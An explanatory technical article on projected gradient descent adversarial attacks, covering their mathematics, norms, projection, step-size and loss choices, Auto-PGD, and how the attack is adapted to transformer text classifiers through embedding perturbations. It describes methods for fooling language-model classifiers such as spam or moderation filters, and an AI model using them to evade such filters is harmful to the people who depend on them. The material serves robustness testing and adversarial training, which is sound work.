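# Projected gradient descent attacks on transformer text classifiers, and the libraries that implement them

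## What is a projected gradient descent attack, and what is a transformer classifier?

Projected gradient descent (PGD) finds a small change to a model's input that makes the model give a wrong output. It starts from an input that the model handles correctly and computes how small changes to that input would affect the model's error. It then moves the input a short way in the direction that raises the error. If the result is further from the original than a fixed limit, PGD replaces it with the nearest point within the limit, a step called projection. It repeats these steps, usually between a handful and a hundred times. Researchers developed PGD on image classifiers and use it to measure how easily a model fails and to train models that fail less easily.

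A transformer classifier is a neural network that assigns one label to a whole text, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. These models are small by today's standards and still commonly used to filter spam, moderate content and sort support requests, largely because they are fast. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, puts the time per decision at 10 to 70 milliseconds for a specialised model and half a second to five seconds for a large generative model, though the gap depends heavily on hardware and input length.

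PGD cannot be applied directly to text because it makes small changes to its input, such as brightening an image slightly, and a word cannot be changed slightly in the same sense.

### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed within stated limits so that a model gives a wrong output. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They found altered images that looked the same as the originals to people but that a neural network labeled differently. Other networks, including ones with a different design or different training data, often mislabeled the same images.

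An attack must stay "within stated limits" because an attacker with no limits could replace a positive review with a negative one, and the classifier would be right to change its label. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) therefore treat a threat model as part of any claim about robustness. A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and may change. Without one, they argue, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false.

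An attacker may want to cause any error or one particular error. Let $C(x)$ be the label that a classifier gives to input $x$, and let $y$ be the true label. An untargeted attack succeeds when $C(x^{adv}) \neq y$, while a targeted attack succeeds only when $C(x^{adv}) = y^*$, where $y^*$ is a label the attacker chose in advance. The difference is large on ImageNet, an image dataset with very many classes, where an untargeted attack may only make the classifier mistake one breed of sled dog for another. A sentiment model with two labels has only one wrong label for each input, so the two goals are the same.

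PGD is a white-box attack, meaning that the attacker can read the model's weights and compute gradients through the model. Few outsiders have that access to a deployed system, but someone testing their own model always does. Carlini and colleagues justify assuming this access by citing the cryptographic principle that security should not depend on keeping the design secret. They add that a model robust to a white-box attacker is also robust to an attacker who knows less, but the reverse does not hold.

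A perturbation budget, ε, usually limits what the attacker may change. The perturbation δ is the difference between the changed input and the original, and its size under a chosen norm may not exceed ε. For images, the most common norm is $\ell_\infty$, which measures the largest change in any single coordinate, so ε caps the change to each pixel separately. Using such a budget relies on the assumption that a small enough change does not alter the true label. Carlini and colleagues concede that this threat model is "highly limited" as a description of real attackers, but defend it because it is precise enough to test.

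An attack searches for failures directly. Random testing is simpler, but it is poor at finding rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion trials. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing that failure.

### Climbing the loss, and why it is called descent

The search needs a measure of how close the model is to an error, usually the loss used to train the model. For classifiers this is generally the cross-entropy, $-\log p(y \mid x)$, where $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the true label $y$ for the input $x$. A sentiment model that gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 has a loss of about 0.05. At a probability of 0.5 the loss is about 0.69, and with two labels any higher loss means a wrong answer.

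The untargeted attack is then the problem

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y),$$

where θ stands for the model's weights. Training holds the inputs fixed and adjusts θ to lower the loss. The attack holds θ fixed and adjusts the input to raise it. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients in a neural network, serves for both.

An untargeted attack increases the loss $L$, but the method is called "descent" because optimisation theory usually states problems as minimisation, and maximising $L$ is the same as minimising $-L$. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) accordingly describes the attack as projected gradient descent "on the negative loss function". A targeted attack does decrease a loss. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) defines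 it as minimising $L(\theta, x', t)$, the loss computed as though the attacker's chosen label $t$ were the correct one.

### From one step to many

Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest perturbation that would change the label, using a general-purpose optimiser (box-constrained L-BFGS) that was too slow to run inside a training loop. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) replaced it with a single step. The paper's argument starts with a linear model, which computes a weighted sum $w^\top x$. If an attacker moves each of $n$ coordinates by ε in the direction of the sign of its weight, the sum changes by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average magnitude of a weight. The change grows with the number of coordinates, even though no coordinate moves by more than ε. With ε = 0.01 and $m$ = 0.1, a thousand coordinates shift the sum by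 1 and a hundred thousand shift it by 100.

They supposed that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same trick to work, with the gradient of the loss in place of the weights. The result is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x^{adv} = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)).$$

On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, a budget of 0.25 gave a simple softmax classifier an error rate of 99.9%. A more elaborate maxout network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits. For logistic regression, the step increases the loss as much as the $\ell_\infty$ limit allows, but for a deep network it only approximates the worst step, and the approximation is good only to the extent that the loss is close to linear.

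Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) addressed that weakness in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* by taking many small steps and computing a new gradient at each. Each step of their basic iterative method changes every pixel by 1 on a scale of 0 to 255, then clips it to within ε of its original value. Their rule for the number of steps gives 20 at ε = 16. On all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, the iterative method produced better adversarial images than the single step when ε was below 48, with finer perturbations that left the picture recognisable. Above ε = 48, it stopped improving.

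The attack of Mądry and colleagues is nearly the same procedure, begun at a random point of the permitted region. Their larger contribution was a formula that joins attack and defence. For a training set of $N$ examples it is

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \; \max_{\delta_i \in \mathcal{S}} \; L(\theta, x_i + \delta_i, y_i).$$

Here $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the $i$-th input and its true label, $\delta_i$ is the perturbation of that input, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of permitted perturbations. The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the permitted perturbation with the highest loss for each example. The outer minimisation is adversarial training, which chooses weights that make this highest loss low on average. FGSM and the basic iterative method both try to solve the inner problem, but FGSM is cruder. Much also depends on the choice of $\mathcal{S}$. Mądry and colleagues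 criticise an earlier result that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, because an attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn the whole image a uniform grey.

Gradient steps are not guaranteed to solve the inner problem, because the loss of a deep network can have many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 (a set of small colour photographs). The runs ended at different points, but their final losses were similar. From this they conjectured that no other method relying only on gradients would find inputs with much higher loss than PGD.

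Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, 56.1% under one-step FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Testing with FGSM alone would have overstated the network's accuracy under attack by about ten percentage points.

This is good evidence that PGD is a much better test than FGSM on small images, and it made PGD the standard tool for both testing and training. It is weaker evidence for the conjecture, which Mądry and colleagues support with experiments but do not prove. They acknowledge that isolated higher peaks may exist, and their experiments do not involve text.

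PGD is still routinely used on newer systems. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) used untargeted PGD to perturb the image inputs of LLaVA and Llama 3.2 Vision, two models that accept both images and text. This fits the advice in IBM's *Projected Gradient Descent*, a guide page for the HEART testing library, which recommends the attack for continuous inputs and requires a fully differentiable model.

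### From a film review to a label

The transformer is a neural network design that *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced for translation. Many text classifiers are based on *BERT* (2018), a transformer trained to predict hidden words from the words on both sides. Developers fine-tune such a model by training it further on labelled examples of their own task. A tutorial from TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library, fine-tunes a small four-layer BERT on film reviews and tests it on the sentence "this is such an amazing movie!"

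A program called the tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and looks up each token's number in a fixed vocabulary. It also adds a classification token at the start and a separator at the end.

| Token | (classification) | this | is | such | an | amazing | movie | ! | (separator) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 101 | 2023 | 2003 | 2107 | 2019 | 6429 | 3185 | 999 | 102 |

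The tutorial's model takes sequences of 128 tokens, so the tokenizer fills the other 119 places with zeros. A second array, the attention mask, has a one at each of the nine real tokens and a zero at each padding place.

The model then replaces each number with a vector called a token embedding. It looks up the vector in a table that has one row for every entry in the vocabulary, with "amazing" in row 6429. In this model, each row has 512 numbers, learned during training.

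The layers that follow don't account for token order on their own, so they couldn't distinguish "not good, just bad" from "not bad, just good", which contain the same tokens. The model therefore adds to each token embedding a vector that depends only on the token's position. BERT also adds a segment vector, which separates the two texts in tasks that compare a pair and is the same for every token in a single review.

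The vectors then pass through four attention layers. For each position, a layer computes a set of weights over the positions in the sequence and uses them to mix information from those positions into a new vector. The mask excludes padding from this mixing. The vector for "movie" thus comes to reflect that the movie is amazing. The layer then processes each position separately with a small feed-forward network. After the four layers, the model has 128 vectors of 512 numbers each, one per position, and each vector depends on the whole sentence.

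To label a whole text, the classifier needs a single vector, which it produces by pooling. BERT classifiers typically use the final vector at the classification token, as *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) explains. The last layer multiplies the pooled vector by a matrix with one row per label, which gives each label a score, or logit. A softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. With only two labels, a single logit is enough, so TensorFlow's tutorial uses a sigmoid function to convert one logit into the probability that the review is positive. Before fine-tuning, the model gives this enthusiastic sentence a probability of 0.21, which is meaningless because the last layer has not been trained.

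### Where differentiation stops

Every operation from the embeddings to the loss, such as addition or multiplication, has a usable derivative, so backpropagation can compute how a small change in any coordinate of any embedding would change the loss. For the review's nine real tokens, this gives 9 × 512 = 4,608 derivatives, which are all a gradient step needs.

The chain of derivatives breaks one stage earlier, at the token number. This number selects a row in a table, and the table has no row 6429.1, so the loss is defined only at whole numbers and has no derivative with respect to the token number. Moving by a whole number would not help either, because the distance between two token numbers carries no information about how the model will treat the words. For example, the nearby numbers 2019 and 2023 stand for "an" and "this".

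The pixels in the experiments of Kurakin and colleagues were also whole numbers, so whole numbers alone are not the obstacle. Brightness 120 is nearly the same as 121, so an attacker can treat pixels as continuous and round at the end with little loss. Token numbers can't be rounded this way because consecutive numbers can stand for unrelated tokens.

PGD can still run on the embeddings, but the resulting vectors generally match no row of the embedding table. The model can process them, but nobody could produce them by typing a review, so the threat model changes to one where the attacker can supply embeddings directly. Carlini and colleagues point out that work on adversarial examples often implicitly assumes the attacker has direct control of the model's input features, and they name language modelling among the fields where that assumption can fail.

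Researchers have adapted PGD to text in three ways, which differ in what they do about this gap:

- **Perturb the embeddings** and keep the changed vectors as the result. This is an embedding-space attack. It stays closest to PGD on images and suits training and internal testing, where the tester can feed vectors straight into the model.
- **Map the changed embeddings back to tokens**, for instance by taking the nearest row of the table at each position. The result is real text, but the replacement can undo the effect that the search achieved.
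- **Search over token weights.** An embedding can be written as a weighted sum of all the rows in the table, with weight one on the actual token and zero on every other. If the weights may take any non-negative values that sum to one, they can change gradually, and the loss has a gradient with respect to them. The attack moves the weights and finally settles on one token at each position.

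## How does each step of the attack work?

Each iteration of PGD computes the gradient of the loss at the current point, takes a step and projects the result:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \, s(g^t)\big), \qquad g^t = \nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y).$$

Here $s$ turns the gradient into a direction of length one, α is the step size, and Π is the projection to the nearest permitted point. Both $s$ and Π depend on the norm that limits the perturbation. Besides $\ell_\infty$, the common choices are $\ell_2$ (Euclidean length) and $\ell_1$ (the sum of the absolute changes).

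### The direction of the step

Over a short enough distance the loss is nearly linear. For a small step $v$,

$$L(x + v) \approx L(x) + g^\top v = L(x) + \sum_i g_i v_i.$$

The term $L(x)$ does not depend on the step $v$, so the best step maximises $g^\top v$ subject to $\|v\| \le \alpha$. This rule is called steepest descent in optimisation theory, and *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) uses it to give the PGD direction for each norm.

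Under $\ell_\infty$, each coordinate can move by up to α independently of the others. The product $g_i v_i$ is largest when $v_i = \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(g_i)$, so the best step is $\alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(g)$, the same as in FGSM. This step raises the linear approximation by $\alpha \sum_i |g_i|$.

Under $\ell_2$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives $g^\top v \le \|g\|_2 \|v\|_2$, with equality when $v$ points the same way as $g$. The best step is therefore $\alpha g / \|g\|_2$, the gradient rescaled to length $\alpha$, and the gain is $\alpha \|g\|_2$.

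Under $\ell_1$, the step size $\alpha$ limits the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates. Each unit of movement in coordinate $i$ gains $|g_i|$, so the best step moves only the coordinate with the largest $|g_i|$, for a gain of $\alpha \max_i |g_i|$.

### A worked example

Take a classifier with two inputs and the score

$$z = 2x_1 - x_2 - 0.3,$$

which gives the label "positive" when $z > 0$. At $x = (0.5, 0.2)$ the score is 0.5. Suppose that "positive" is correct and that the budget is ε = 0.2.

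A sigmoid turns the score into a probability $p = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$, here 0.62. The gradient of the cross-entropy is $-(1-p)(2, -1)$, or about (−0.76, 0.38). To raise the loss, the attack must lower $x_1$ and raise $x_2$. A single step of size 0.2 gives these results:

| Norm | Perturbation | Changed input | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | (−0.2, 0.2) | (0.3, 0.4) | −0.1 | negative |
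| $\ell_2$ | (−0.179, 0.089) | (0.321, 0.289) | 0.053 | positive |
| $\ell_1$ | (−0.2, 0) | (0.3, 0.2) | 0.1 | positive |

The score is exactly linear, so no other permitted perturbation would lower it further than these do. Only the $\ell_\infty$ attack changes the label. To change it, the $\ell_2$ attack would need a budget above 0.224 and the $\ell_1$ attack a budget above 0.25.

The same ε thus sets a different limit under each norm, and the difference grows with the number of coordinates. To compensate, image researchers choose very different values for each norm. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) gives 8/255 as the standard ε for $\ell_\infty$ and 0.5 for $\ell_2$, and uses 12 for $\ell_1$.

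The $\ell_1$ direction is easy to get wrong in code. GitHub's *[FIX + Enhancement] FGM and PGD*, a correction proposed for an attack library, concerns code that divided the whole gradient by its $\ell_1$ norm. Such a step has the right length but spreads the movement over all coordinates. In the example it would move the input by (−0.133, 0.067) and leave the score at 0.167 instead of 0.1. The correction also extends the step to any norm $\ell_p$ with $p \ge 1$. Coordinate $i$ of the direction is

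$$\left(\frac{|g_i|}{\|g\|_q}\right)^{q/p} \mathrm{sign}(g_i), \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1,$$

and the three steps above are special or limiting cases.

### Projection

Projection finds the point in the permitted region that is nearest in Euclidean distance, whichever norm defines the region. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) writes the projection as $\arg\min_{\xi' \in \mathcal{S}} \|\xi' - \xi\|_2$, where ξ is the point after the step and $\mathcal{S}$ is the permitted region.

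For $\ell_\infty$, the region is a box around the original input. Squared Euclidean distance is a sum over coordinates, so the projection clips each coordinate of $\delta$ separately to $[-\varepsilon, \varepsilon]$. For $\ell_2$, the region is a ball. If $\|\delta\|_2 > \varepsilon$, the projection multiplies $\delta$ by $\varepsilon / \|\delta\|_2$, which shrinks it to length $\varepsilon$ without changing its direction.

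It is tempting to rescale in the same way for $\ell_1$, multiplying δ by $\varepsilon / \|\delta\|_1$. The result satisfies the limit but is generally not the nearest permitted point. *Accelerated Projected Gradient Method for Linear Inverse Problems with Sparsity Constraints* (2007) contains a proof that the nearest point comes from soft thresholding, which shrinks every coordinate by the same amount and stops at zero. *PARNES* (2009) gives the calculation in explicit form:

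1. If $\|\delta\|_1 \le \varepsilon$, leave δ unchanged.
2. Otherwise, sort the absolute values of the coordinates from largest to smallest, $a_1 \ge a_2 \ge \dots \ge a_d$.
3. For each $k$, compute $\eta_k = (a_1 + \dots + a_k - \varepsilon)/k$, and take the largest $k$ for which $\eta_k \le a_k$.
4. Replace each $\delta_i$ by $\mathrm{sign}(\delta_i) \max(0, |\delta_i| - \eta_k)$.

Suppose an attack on the example above has reached δ = (−0.30, 0.05), whose $\ell_1$ norm is 0.35. For $k = 1$ the threshold is 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10, which is below 0.30. For $k = 2$ it is (0.35 − 0.20)/2 = 0.075, which is above the second value of 0.05, so $k = 1$. Moving both coordinates 0.10 toward zero, and stopping at zero, gives (−0.20, 0), which is 0.112 from the starting point. Rescaling instead gives (−0.171, 0.029), which is 0.130 away. The choice also affects the attack, because the score is 0.1 at the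 projected point and 0.129 at the rescaled one.

Rescaling a point outside an $\ell_2$ ball toward the centre gives the nearest point in the ball, because the ball is round and the line to the centre meets its surface at a right angle. In two dimensions, the $\ell_1$ region is a diamond with diagonal sides. The shortest route to a side is perpendicular to it and reduces the size of both coordinates by the same amount. Rescaling reduces them by the same proportion instead, so it generally doesn't give the nearest point.

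Computing the $\ell_1$ projection by sorting takes time that grows as $d \log d$ for $d$ coordinates. Faster methods avoid a full sort, and *Parallel Newton methods for the continuous quadratic knapsack problem* (2026) describes one published by Condat in 2016 as the most widely used. The same algorithms can compute the projection onto the probability simplex that attacks on token weights need.

### Further difficulties with $\ell_1$

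Moving a single coordinate per step works best for one step but is slow over many. The film review in the previous section has 4,608 embedding coordinates, so forty such steps could change at most forty of them. Tramèr and Boneh's alternative, SLIDE, moves every coordinate whose gradient magnitude is above a chosen percentile by the same amount, in the direction of its gradient's sign. It skips coordinates already at the end of their allowed range.

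Images have such a range because each pixel must stay between 0 and 1. Earlier $\ell_1$ attacks projected onto the $\ell_1$ region first and then clipped the pixels. Croce and Hein prove that this order can give the wrong point. For example, with two pixels at (0.9, 0.5), a budget of 0.3 and a step that reaches (1.5, 0.6), the $\ell_1$ projection gives (1.2, 0.5). Clipping then gives (1.0, 0.5), a total change of only 0.1. The nearest point that meets both limits is (1.0, 0.6), a total change of 0.2. Their exact projection takes no more computation than the ordinary one, and it strengthened the attacks in almost all of their CIFAR-10 experiments.

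Croce and Hein also show that the range limit spreads the best step over more coordinates, since a pixel that reaches 0 or 1 leaves the rest of the budget for others. Their attack starts by changing a fifth of the coordinates at once and adjusts that number as it runs. A fixed rule like SLIDE's can miss perturbations, and *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) notes that Croce and Hein's set of $\ell_1$ attacks finds some perturbations of many coordinates that SLIDE misses. Token embeddings have no fixed range, so attacks on them don't have to combine two limits, but changing one coordinate per step is still slow.

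### Repeating the step

The repeated $\ell_\infty$ attack on the example, with α = 0.05 and no random start, runs as follows:

| Step | After the gradient step | After projection | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | (0.50, 0.20) | 0.50 |
| 1 | (0.45, 0.25) | (0.45, 0.25) | 0.35 |
| 2 | (0.40, 0.30) | (0.40, 0.30) | 0.20 |
| 3 | (0.35, 0.35) | (0.35, 0.35) | 0.05 |
| 4 | (0.30, 0.40) | (0.30, 0.40) | −0.10 |
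| 5 | (0.25, 0.45) | (0.30, 0.40) | −0.10 |

The first four steps stay within the budget, so projection changes nothing. The label flips at the fourth step. The fifth would lower the score to −0.25, but it puts both coordinates 0.25 away from their original values. Clipping undoes the step by returning them to 0.20 away, and it would undo any further step in the same way.

A single FGSM step of 0.2 reaches this point at once because the gradient of a linear model has the same signs everywhere.

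### Random starts and restarts

In this example, every starting point leads to the same final point given enough steps, but in a deep network, different starting points can lead to different peaks of the loss. For $\ell_\infty$, a random start draws each coordinate of δ uniformly between −ε and ε. A restart repeats the search from a new random point.

Gowal and colleagues show that an attack with a single start can fail even on a linear model if the model has three labels. In their example, the input has one coordinate and the correct label is 0. Moving right raises the score of label 1, but never enough to overtake label 0 within the budget, while moving left raises the score of label 2 enough to overtake label 0. An attack that follows whichever wrong label is closest will go right from half of the starting points and fail. With two random starts, the attack succeeds with probability $1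 - 0.5^2 = 75\%$.

When the test was repeated on a million random linear classifiers with three labels, PGD with two restarts succeeded in 96.16% of the cases where success was possible. The proposed remedy, MultiTargeted, runs a separate attack towards each wrong label and succeeds in all such cases on linear models. But a sentiment model with two labels has only one wrong label, so MultiTargeted is the same there as ordinary PGD with a margin loss.

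Experiments by Mądry and colleagues on their adversarially trained MNIST network show the effect of more steps and restarts. The last column gives the number of gradient computations per image, which is steps multiplied by starts.

| Steps | Starts | Accuracy under attack | Gradients per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 93.2% | 40 |
| 100 | 1 | 91.8% | 100 |
| 40 | 20 | 90.4% | 800 |
| 100 | 20 | 89.3% | 2,000 |

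Fifty times as much computation lowered the measured accuracy by 3.9 percentage points. Gowal and colleagues suggest tuning the other settings with one start, then adding as many restarts as the available computing resources allow.

An input counts as correctly classified under attack only if every restart fails, because a real attacker needs only one success. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) uses three restarts of 20 steps and keeps the worst result for each image. Averaging accuracy over the restarts would overstate the model's robustness.

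### Keeping the best point

The last point an attack reaches is not always the best one it visited. Suppose the loss along one coordinate peaks at δ = 0.12, and the attack starts at zero and takes steps of 0.05. It visits 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15, then alternates between 0.10 and 0.15. The loss is usually higher at one of these two points than at the other, and which one the attack ends on depends on whether the number of steps is odd or even.

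The algorithm of Gowal and colleagues keeps track of the best point found across all steps and restarts, and returns it at the end. If the tester only wants to know whether the label can change, the search can stop at the first misclassified point. Adversarial training uses the size of the loss, so the natural choice there is the point with the highest loss.

### Step size and number of steps

The step size α has to be large enough for the attack to use its full perturbation budget $\varepsilon$. Under $\ell_\infty$, $T$ steps of size α can move a coordinate by at most $\alpha T$, so reaching the boundary from the original input requires $\alpha T \ge \varepsilon$. Reaching it from a random start at the opposite boundary requires $\alpha T \ge 2\varepsilon$.

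On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 with ε = 0.3, for a total distance of 1.33ε. On CIFAR-10, they trained with 7 steps of 2 and ε = 8, for a total of 1.75ε. These distances are enough to reach the boundary from the original input, but not always to cross the region from one side to the other. Their twenty-step test on CIFAR-10 had a total of 5ε, as did Durgule's twenty steps of 0.25ε.

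These totals assume that the steps all point the same way. In practice some cancel out, and *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) reports that some standard step sizes left the perturbation well inside the boundary, so the effective budget was much smaller than the stated ε. The paper's rule for choosing the step size treats the search as a random walk. Under $\ell_2$, $T$ unrelated steps of length α cover a distance of about $\alpha\sqrt{T}$, so reaching the boundary takes a step size of about $\varepsilon/\sqrt{T}$, or 0.22ε for 20 steps and 0.1ε for 100.

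Large steps reach the boundary easily but overshoot the peaks. For a simple, very wide network and a small $\ell_2$ budget, *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* (2020) proves that PGD with step size $\alpha$ ends within a distance of order $\sqrt{\alpha}$ of a local optimum after on the order of $1/\alpha^2$ steps. Quartering the step size therefore halves the bound on the distance but multiplies the bound on the number of steps by sixteen. These conditions are too narrow for the bounds to predict how a real transformer behaves, but the bounds describe the trade-off well.

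No fixed setting suits every model. Gowal and colleagues found that the popular combination of sign steps, cross-entropy loss and a fixed step size of around ε/10 was not the best choice for any image dataset or model they tried. Default PGD had made some weak models look robust, so *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018) recommends a grid search over the attack's settings and many restarts.

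### The choice of loss

PGD can maximise any differentiable function that rises as the model approaches an error. Cross-entropy is the usual choice, but its gradient can vanish. For a model with logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ and probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$, the gradient is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i \nabla_x z_i.$$

When the model gives the correct label a probability $p_y$ close to 1, every other $p_i$ is close to 0, so all the terms are nearly zero.

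The worked example shows this in numbers. Multiplying its score by a positive constant changes the confidence but never the label. Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, use this fact to confuse attackers who can see only a model's output scores. Here it leads to the following gradients at $x = (0.5, 0.2)$:

| Multiplier | Score | $1 - p$ | Exact gradient |
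|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.378 | (−0.76, 0.38) |
| 10 | 5 | 0.0067 | (−0.13, 0.067) |
| 40 | 20 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | (−1.6 × 10⁻⁷, 8.2 × 10⁻⁸) |

The sign step and the $\ell_2$ step both ignore the gradient's size, so a small gradient is a problem only when rounding turns it into zero. Single precision, the 32-bit number format common in machine learning, rounds $p$ to 1 once the score exceeds about 17, so a program that computes $1 - p$ by subtraction gets exactly zero. At a multiplier of 40, the sign step becomes (0, 0) and the attack never moves, although the model is just as easy to fool as before.

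*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) demonstrates the same effect, a form of gradient masking, on a published CIFAR-10 classifier. The classifier's gradient was zero in almost every coordinate, and 100 steps of PGD did little. Dividing the logits by a constant restored the gradient and gave a much more accurate measurement of its robustness.

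A margin loss avoids the problem by working on the logits directly:

$$\mathrm{Margin}(x, y) = \max_{i \ne y} z_i - z_y.$$

It is positive exactly when some wrong label has a higher score than the correct one. In the worked example it equals $-z$, and its gradient is (−2, 1) times the multiplier, no matter how confident the model is.

With two labels, the cross-entropy equals $\log(1 + e^{m})$, where $m$ is the margin loss. This always increases with $m$, so the gradients of the two losses point in the same direction and differ only in length. For a sentiment model attacked with sign steps or normalised $\ell_2$ steps, the two losses therefore give the same attack except for rounding errors, and the margin loss is the safer choice. With three or more labels, the directions can differ because cross-entropy combines the gradients of all the wrong labels, while the margin loss uses only the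 closest one.

The margin loss still depends on the scale of the logits. Croce and Hein's difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss removes this dependence by dividing the margin by the gap between the largest and the third-largest logit. A two-label model has no third logit, so the DLR loss does not work on it. The targeted version needs at least four labels.

Gowal and colleagues found that cross-entropy and the margin loss usually performed about equally well. Croce and Hein found a larger difference on 43 image classifiers trained to resist $\ell_\infty$ attacks. Their best standard version of PGD reduced average accuracy to 54.84% with cross-entropy, 50.42% with the margin loss and 50.47% with DLR. On individual models, the margin loss was up to 21% worse than DLR and at most 5% better.

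### Momentum

A plain attack uses only the current gradient, so it can zigzag or stop at a poor local peak. Momentum adds a memory of earlier gradients. For $\ell_\infty$, the version in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) replaces the gradient with a running sum:

$$m^{t+1} = \mu m^t + \frac{g^t}{\|g^t\|_1}, \qquad x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(m^{t+1})\big).$$

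The decay factor μ controls how much of the old sum remains. Dividing each gradient by its $\ell_1$ norm keeps only its direction, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains, so one unusually large gradient does not dominate the sum. If a coordinate of the normalised gradient is 0.6, −0.2 and 0.5 on three successive steps, an attack without momentum moves up, down and up along that coordinate. With μ = 1, the sums are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.9, so the attack moves up each time.

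The method was designed partly to make adversarial examples that also fool other models, which matters less to someone testing their own model. Gowal and colleagues got their most consistent results with Adam, an optimiser that combines momentum with a separate step size for each coordinate. They usually start with the margin loss and a step size of 0.1, divide the step size by ten halfway through the attack and again at three quarters, and then tune these values for each model.

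### Auto-PGD

Auto-PGD, which Croce and Hein introduced in the same 2020 paper as the DLR loss, chooses the step size automatically, and the user sets only the number of steps. The attack starts with large steps to explore the permitted region and shortens them when progress stalls.

Each iteration first computes an ordinary PGD step, $u^{t+1} = \Pi(x^t + \alpha \, s(g^t))$. It then combines this step with the previous movement and projects again:

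$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + 0.75\,(u^{t+1} - x^t) + 0.25\,(x^t - x^{t-1})\big).$$

The first step size is 2ε, enough to cross the whole region. In the worked example, the first step would go past the corner, and clipping would bring it back to the worst case at (0.3, 0.4).

The algorithm reviews the step size at fixed checkpoints, which come closer together as the search proceeds. In a run of 100 steps they fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each one, Auto-PGD halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

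- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found has not improved since then.

After halving the step size, the search continues from the best point found so far. Allowing more steps lengthens the exploration phase, so the first 100 steps of a 1,000-step run differ from a complete 100-step run.

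Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of ordinary PGD on the same 43 classifiers. The six versions used step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, each with and without momentum. With equal numbers of steps, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 classifiers when the attacks used cross-entropy loss, 37 when they used the margin loss and 35 when they used the DLR loss. Most of the exceptions were classifiers with masked gradients, on which a constant step size of 2ε worked best.

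Auto-PGD lowered accuracy by an average of 0.84 percentage points more than the best single setting of ordinary PGD with cross-entropy, and 0.96 more with the margin loss. These gains were modest compared with the 4.4-point drop from replacing cross-entropy with the margin loss. Auto-PGD's main advantage is that it reaches this strength without searching for the right step size. This is useful for text embeddings, where the settings that work for pixels offer little guidance.

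## How are token embeddings attacked, and how large is a small change?

An embedding-space attack leaves the text alone and changes the vectors that the model looks up for it. Let $E$ be the matrix of token embeddings for one text, with a row for each of its $n$ tokens and $d$ columns, where $d$ is the width of the vectors. The perturbation δ is a matrix of the same shape, and each iteration computes

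$$\delta^{t+1} = \Pi\big(\delta^t + \alpha \, s(G^t)\big), \qquad G^t = \nabla_\delta L(\theta, E + \delta^t, y).$$

This is the image attack with $n \times d$ coordinates in place of pixels. Choosing ε is the difficult part, because researchers can't judge a change to an embedding by eye, as they can judge whether a change of 8/255 per pixel is visible in an image. The tester therefore needs another measure of what counts as small.

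### Why ε depends on the scale of the embeddings

In *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) knew of no earlier work that used adversarial training to improve a text model. Their classifier was an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word. They joined a text's word embeddings into one long vector and took a single step of $\ell_2$ length ε along the gradient.

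They also noticed that a model can make a fixed ε harmless by enlarging its embeddings, since training adjusts the embeddings as well as the other weights. Suppose a model multiplies an embedding coordinate of 1 by a weight of 2, so that a perturbation of 0.1 changes the product by 0.2. If training makes the coordinate ten times larger and the weight ten times smaller, the product is still 2, but the same perturbation changes it by only 0.02. The model treats real text exactly as before but appears ten times more robust.

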